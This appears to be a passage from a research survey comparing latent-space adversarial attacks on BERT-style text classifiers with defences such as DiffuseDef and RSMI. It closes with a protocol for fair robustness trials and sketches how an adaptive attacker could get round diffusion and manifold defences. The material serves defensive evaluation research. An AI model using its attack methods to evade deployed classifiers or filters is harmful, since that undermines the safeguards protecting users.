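Researchers have tested most latent-space attacks only on undefended classifiers. In the T3 paper, Wang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three defences against their own attack: adversarial training, interval bounds, and using a language model such as GPT-2 to flag unnatural sentences. They also point out that adversarial training works less well when the defender can't predict the attack, which is usually the case.

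Four other papers do run such an attack on defended classifiers. In three of them, by Wang and colleagues (the CAT-Gen paper), Xu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues (the T-PGD paper), the defence is training on attacked texts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, run T-PGD against a wider range:

- FreeLB++, an improved version of FreeLB's training on shifted embeddings
- InfoBERT, which adds a regulariser based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another
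- RSMI, which combines randomised smoothing with masked words
- DiffuseDef, their own method, which cleans the hidden states of a classifier already trained with FreeLB++ or RSMI

The tests also include SemAttack, a 2022 attack that applies an optimisation method from image research to the embedding layer. It is a borderline case for this section, but close enough to include.

The table gives the percentage of attacked texts that the classifier still labels correctly. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for AG News and the second for IMDB. For SST-2, the percentage covers only sentences that BERT labelled correctly before the attack.

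| Attack | Defence | Dataset | No defence | With defence | New texts for the defended model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Gen | Training on TextFooler texts | Amazon | 49.3 | 52.7 | No |
| CAT-Gen | Training on texts from Alzantot's attack | Amazon | 49.3 | 51.2 | No |
| CAT-Gen | Training on CAT-Gen texts | Amazon | 49.3 | 92.5 | No |
| Xu's autoencoder | Training on HotFlip texts | Yelp | 74.0 | 83.2 | Unclear |
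| Xu's autoencoder | Training on TextFooler texts | Yelp | 74.0 | 86.3 | Unclear |
| Xu's autoencoder | Training with the autoencoder | Yelp | 74.0 | 90.0 | Unclear |
| T-PGD | Training on attacked texts | SST-2 | 7.8 | 16.2 | Yes |
| T-PGD | InfoBERT | AG News / IMDB | 8.8 / 3.0 | 32.1 / 25.4 | Yes |
| T-PGD | FreeLB++ | AG News / IMDB | 8.8 / 3.0 | 19.6 / 15.5 | Yes |
| T-PGD | RSMI | AG News / IMDB | 8.8 / 3.0 | 79.6 / 43.3 | Yes |
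| T-PGD | DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | AG News / IMDB | 8.8 / 3.0 | 59.4 / 50.3 | Yes |
| T-PGD | DiffuseDef on RSMI | AG News / IMDB | 8.8 / 3.0 | 81.7 / 48.4 | Yes |
| SemAttack | InfoBERT | AG News / IMDB | 41.5 / 1.3 | 47.1 / 2.0 | Yes |
| SemAttack | FreeLB++ | AG News / IMDB | 41.5 / 1.3 | 58.2 / 3.4 | Yes |
| SemAttack | DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | AG News / IMDB | 41.5 / 1.3 | 68.1 / 28.2 | Yes |

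No row in the table tests interval bounds, the voting certificates of SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED, or training inside a hull of synonyms, as in ASCC and DNE. RSMI is related to certified voting, but its figures are ordinary accuracy under attack. The table also omits three attacks: T3, GBDA and the random search of Zhao and colleagues. CAT-Gen is the only attack in the table that rewrites a whole text, and its texts were written to fool a different classifier. Tests of the missing pairings may exist elsewhere.

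### Texts aimed at another classifier

The CAT-Gen rows use 1,000 texts that had fooled an earlier copy of the classifier. Training on TextFooler texts raised accuracy on these texts by 3.4 points, and training on texts from Alzantot's attack raised it by 1.9. Retraining alone had already changed the classifier's answer on about half of them, so gains this small could be chance. Training against word swaps therefore gave little or no protection against decoded reviews. Training on CAT-Gen texts likewise did not improve accuracy on TextFooler texts, which was 84.4% with it and 84.7% without.

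Training on CAT-Gen texts raised accuracy on other CAT-Gen texts to 92.5%, about the same as on unaltered reviews. This doesn't establish a complete defence, because the test texts came from the same decoder and attack as the training texts. The classifier may also have learned a shortcut. If every training text had fooled the old classifier, each label was the opposite of the old classifier's prediction. A new classifier could then score well by recognising the decoder's style and reversing the prediction it would otherwise make. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody asked readers for the correct labels.

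Xu and colleagues trained the classifier and the attacking autoencoder together, with one attacking step for every two defending steps. The classifier gained 16 points against the autoencoder's texts but only 2.9 against TextFooler.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, training on word swaps seemed to help against decoded text. The classifier trained on TextFooler texts gained 12.3 points against the autoencoder but only 0.9 against TextFooler itself. The classifier trained on HotFlip texts gained 9.2 points against the autoencoder and lost 14 against HotFlip. A defence would normally help more against the attack it was trained on than against an unfamiliar one. A likely explanation for these results is that the word-swap attacks searched for new texts each time, while the autoencoder kept producing texts that had worked on the original classifier. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained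 the autoencoder for each defended classifier.

The 90.0% is also suspiciously high. Annotators recovered the original sentiment in only 64% of the sampled texts from this version of the autoencoder, and couldn't tell in 28%. A classifier that relied on the same clues as the annotators would get the 64% right and guess correctly on half of the 28%, about 78% in total. If the sample is typical of the autoencoder's output, the defended classifier must partly rely on clues that readers don't use, such as words the autoencoder tends to produce, and those clues wouldn't help against a different attacker.

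*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of ready-made adversarial texts known as AdvGLUE, has a similar weakness. It applies 14 attacks to GLUE tasks and uses crowd workers to check that the results are valid. Language models perform poorly on it. The human checks are a strength, but an overall score across 14 attacks doesn't measure how a defence handles decoded text. The texts also predate the defence, so they can't be tailored to its weak points.

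In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, texts that T-PGD generated to fool BERT also fooled RoBERTa 45.3% of the time. When T-PGD could query RoBERTa during the search, it succeeded 94.8% of the time, though its gradients still came from a local BERT. For BERT-ATTACK, the two figures were 11.0% and 93.5%. A defender who tested RoBERTa only on texts generated against BERT would greatly overestimate its robustness.

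### T-PGD against defended classifiers

The T-PGD trials are more informative because the attack responds to the defended classifier. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues added adversarial texts to BERT's training data and attacked the retrained model. T-PGD's success rate on SST-2 fell from 92.2% to 83.8%, while TextFooler's rose from 86.4% to 87.4%. Training on a fixed batch of attacked texts gave weak protection, as it did in the early experiments with word swaps.

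Li and colleagues (not the BERT-ATTACK team) gave T-PGD access to the defended classifier's gradients and ran it on 1,000 texts per dataset. FreeLB++ improved accuracy much less under T-PGD than under TextFooler, which swaps words. On AG News, it raised accuracy from 10.2% to 54.7% under TextFooler, but only from 8.8% to 19.6% under T-PGD. On IMDB, it added 36.5 percentage points under TextFooler and 12.5 under T-PGD.

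That may seem odd, because T-PGD takes the same kind of gradient steps on embeddings that FreeLB uses in training. The explanation is probably that FreeLB's shifts usually stop well before they reach another word, while T-PGD continues until the decoder produces a new one. FreeLB++ easily beats InfoBERT under TextFooler, but InfoBERT does better under T-PGD on both datasets. A ranking of defences based on word swaps can therefore be wrong for decoded text.

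Decoding may be only part of the reason, though. T-PGD used the classifier's weights, while TextFooler used only its scores. Li and colleagues didn't run the version of T-PGD that uses only labels, so their results don't separate the effect of the decoder from that of better access.

They also did not ask readers whether the altered texts kept their labels. In Yuan and colleagues' own study, judges recovered the original label for 68% of T-PGD's SST-2 texts. If the same share held for AG News, T-PGD would have produced valid errors on about 51% of the articles. FreeLB++'s robust accuracy would then be at most about 44%, compared with the measured 19.6%, and still far below its 95.0% on unaltered articles.

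RSMI's 79.6% accuracy under T-PGD on AG News is suspect for another reason. The same classifier was only 52.6% accurate under TextFooler, an attack that uses less information. When an attack that uses gradients does so much worse than one that doesn't, the gradients are probably unreliable. RSMI changes the text randomly, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. On IMDB, T-PGD was the stronger attack, as expected, with accuracy at 43.3% compared with 60.0% under TextFooler.

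### Moving a vector back towards ordinary text

DiffuseDef belongs to a family of defences that repair the hidden representation of a suspicious text before classifying it. They assume that ordinary texts fill only a small part of the vector space, called the manifold, and that an attack pushes a text off it.

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) applies this idea directly. As *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) describes it, the method first trains a generative model called InfoGAN on the vectors of normal texts. InfoGAN contains a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into vectors resembling the real ones. The defence then projects each input's vector $h$ onto the set of vectors that $G$ can produce:

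$$\hat h=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-h\|.$$

The classifier labels $\hat h$ instead of $h$.

Suppose the vectors of ordinary reviews lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with positive reviews to the right of zero and negative ones to the left. A positive review has the vector $(0.6,\,0)$. An attacker swaps some words, which changes the vector to $(0.5,\,1.2)$. The classifier has seen no training data in that part of the plane, and it mislabels the review. Projecting the vector onto the horizontal axis gives $(0.5,\,0)$, which the classifier labels correctly.

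DiffuseDef has no explicit map of the manifold. It trains one extra transformer layer to remove noise from the hidden states of clean texts. The training adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to a hidden state $h$,

$$h_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, so later steps contain more noise. The layer sees $h_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\varepsilon$. The rest of the network stays frozen.

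When a text arrives, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of its hidden state and adds one step of noise to each, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 per number. It then runs five denoising steps. With $\hat\varepsilon$ for the predicted noise, each step computes

$$h_{t-1}=\frac{h_t-c_t\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t\zeta,$$

where $c_t$, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are constants for that step and $\zeta$ is a little fresh noise. The constant $c_t$ sets how much of the predicted noise the step subtracts. Finally, it averages the ten results and classifies the average. Because it removes more steps of noise than it first added, the layer can also remove part of the attacker's change, provided that change resembles noise.

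In one example, the attack replaced "Manchester United" with "Manchester Nations" in a football story, and the classifier's answer changed from sport to world news. Li and colleagues decoded the cleaned hidden states with BERT's output layer for masked words. After three denoising steps, "nations" had disappeared and the answer was sport again. After five, "united" was back. Cleaning also damaged details in the unaltered story, where the same five steps removed "forced" and "embarrassing", but "Manchester United" and "Liverpool" remained and kept the topic clear.

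Adding DiffuseDef to FreeLB++ greatly improved accuracy against word swaps. Under the TextFooler attack, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered text barely changed. DiffuseDef needs about 267 billion operations per text, compared with 46 billion for BERT alone and 459 billion for SAFER or RanMASK with ten copies.

It is less clear why DiffuseDef works so well. On AG News, leaving out the averaging reduced accuracy under TextFooler from 84.5% to 64.2%, and leaving out the denoising reduced it to 57.1%. Starting from an ordinary classifier instead of a FreeLB++ one reduced it only to 80.3%, so training on shifted embeddings contributed little. But the cleaned vectors of attacked texts were still far from those of the originals, at an average distance of 10.66, only 15% less than the 12.53 with FreeLB++ alone.

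A randomised classifier adds noise to the scores that TextFooler uses to rank words. Li and colleagues give this as one reason defences with random hidden states take more queries to break. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disrupting the attacker's ranking. An attacker could undo part of this effect by repeating each query and averaging the scores.

T-PGD reduced accuracy further, to 59.4% on AG News and 50.3% on IMDB for DiffuseDef on FreeLB++. Those figures are still 39.8 and 34.8 points above FreeLB++ alone, so the cleaning helps against an attack that decodes shifted vectors. Adding DiffuseDef to RSMI helped much less, raising accuracy by 2.1 points on AG News and 5.1 on IMDB.

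### When the altered text is already ordinary

A defence that moves vectors back to the manifold can't correct the classifier's error on a text whose vector is already there. In the example with the plane, suppose the attacker's decoder generates a fluent positive review whose vector is $(0.3,\,0)$. Projection doesn't change this vector, so if the classifier misclassifies it, the error remains. DiffuseDef's layer has the same limitation, because it learned to leave the hidden states of ordinary texts roughly unchanged.

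An error on such a text is a failure of generalisation, like any mistake on an ordinary test set, except that the attacker searched for it. The remedy would then be a more accurate classifier, and training on decoded texts might produce one. Accuracy on unaltered text rose in all three experiments that tried this: from 91.9% to 92.4% for CAT-Gen, from 96.8% to 97.2% for Xu and colleagues, and from 89.9% to 90.5% for T-PGD. But in the CAT-Gen experiment, training on TextFooler texts raised it to 92.7%, so the benefit isn't specific to decoded text.

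Detectors, which reject suspicious texts instead of repairing them, have the same weakness. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* describes one called FGWS, which assumes that attackers tend to use words that were rare in the classifier's training data. A decoder trained on ordinary reviews shouldn't be especially likely to produce them. GPT-2, the detector suggested in the T3 paper, would also have trouble flagging fluent sentences.

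It is uncertain whether existing attacks can exploit this weakness, because many of the texts they produce aren't ordinary. CAT-Gen's reviews had less than half the perplexity of TextFooler's under two of three language models, but scored as slightly less natural under the third (359 against 337). In Yuan and colleagues' attacks on BERT on AG News, T-PGD raised perplexity by 625 and TextFooler by 454. T-PGD's texts were therefore probably odd enough for DiffuseDef to clean up some of them, and the T-PGD results don't show how DiffuseDef would handle text that reads normally. Attacks that generate text with a modern autoencoder or a large language model would be a harder test.

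The attack may also be harder in practice because a sentence typical of the decoder's training data can have an unusual vector in the classifier's space, especially if the two models were trained on different kinds of text. Researchers could measure this by passing decoded sentences through the classifier's encoder and checking how far the defence moves the resulting vectors.

### How to run a fair trial

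A fair test would attack the same classifier with and without the defence, using three methods with equal budgets: word swaps, decoded text from random shifts, and decoded text from optimised shifts. The random shifts are a control, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. If a defence stops optimised shifts no better than random ones, it may only have made the gradient harder to use.

The decoder needs testing before the attack begins. In the T3 experiments, a question-answering model gave exactly the right answer 60.0% of the time on unaltered texts. Attacks with the tree autoencoder cut this to 15.0% when they shifted word vectors and 29.3% when they shifted the sentence vector. With a standard LSTM autoencoder, the score fell only to 51.3%, and a researcher using that decoder alone could easily have concluded that the model was robust. The trial should therefore also decode unshifted vectors,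 and check how often the decoded text keeps the original label and how often it already fools the classifier, so that reconstruction errors aren't counted as successful attacks.

Tests should also let attackers choose how to use the decoded text, such as where to insert it. Wang and colleagues took sentences that T3 had generated to attack one BERT model and added them to reviews given to another. The second model gave the attacker's chosen label 82.0% of the time when the sentence was at the front of the review and 67.8% when it was in the middle.

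Accuracy under attack depends on when the search stops, so the trial should report it after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. In Li and colleagues' tests on AG News, TextFooler needed an average of 877 queries against DiffuseDef and 426 against FreeLB++, so a limit between those numbers would exaggerate the difference in robustness. The trial should also report computing time for both the attack and the defence.

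An adaptive attacker must know the defence and have time to work around it. Against DiffuseDef, that means computing gradients through the denoising steps and averaging them over many draws of noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed list a similar technique from image research among the methods that could move to text. It computes gradients through a cleaning defence one segment at a time. They also cover three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers and argue that new diffusion attacks should be tested against such defences. Li and colleagues themselves name attacks designed for DiffuseDef as a risk. Against the manifold defence, the attacker could search over the generator's input $z$, because projection doesn't move a vector that the generator can already produce. The attacker would still have to find a sentence whose vector lies close to the generated one.

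If a randomised classifier mislabels a text 2% of the time, an attacker who submits it 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error. This is a weakness in a filter that allows unlimited attempts, but the text does not reliably fool the classifier. Researchers should therefore rerun each successful text with fresh noise and report how often it succeeds. They should also count a text as defended only if every attack on it fails, so that a defence doesn't look strong just because misleading gradients caused one attack to fail.

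For a classifier with a certificate, the trial should report separate success rates for decoded texts inside and outside the certified set.

People then have to label the successful texts without seeing the originals, and they need a "can't tell" option. They should also label unaltered texts and unshifted reconstructions, mixed in with the rest, to show how many errors come from careless reading or a poor decoder. A text should count as a break only if most readers give it the original label. The rule for ties can change the results considerably. In the question-answering part of the T3 study, the readers' score on altered texts rose from 82.9 to 89.2 when Wang and colleagues resolved ties in favour of the right answer instead of at random.

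The sample must be large enough to compare defences. If readers accept 68% of 100 texts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and halving it takes 400 texts. The defended and undefended classifiers each need their own sample, because an attack may have to distort a text more to fool the defended one. If readers judged only the texts that fooled the undefended classifier, the trial could overestimate how many attacks on the defended one are valid.
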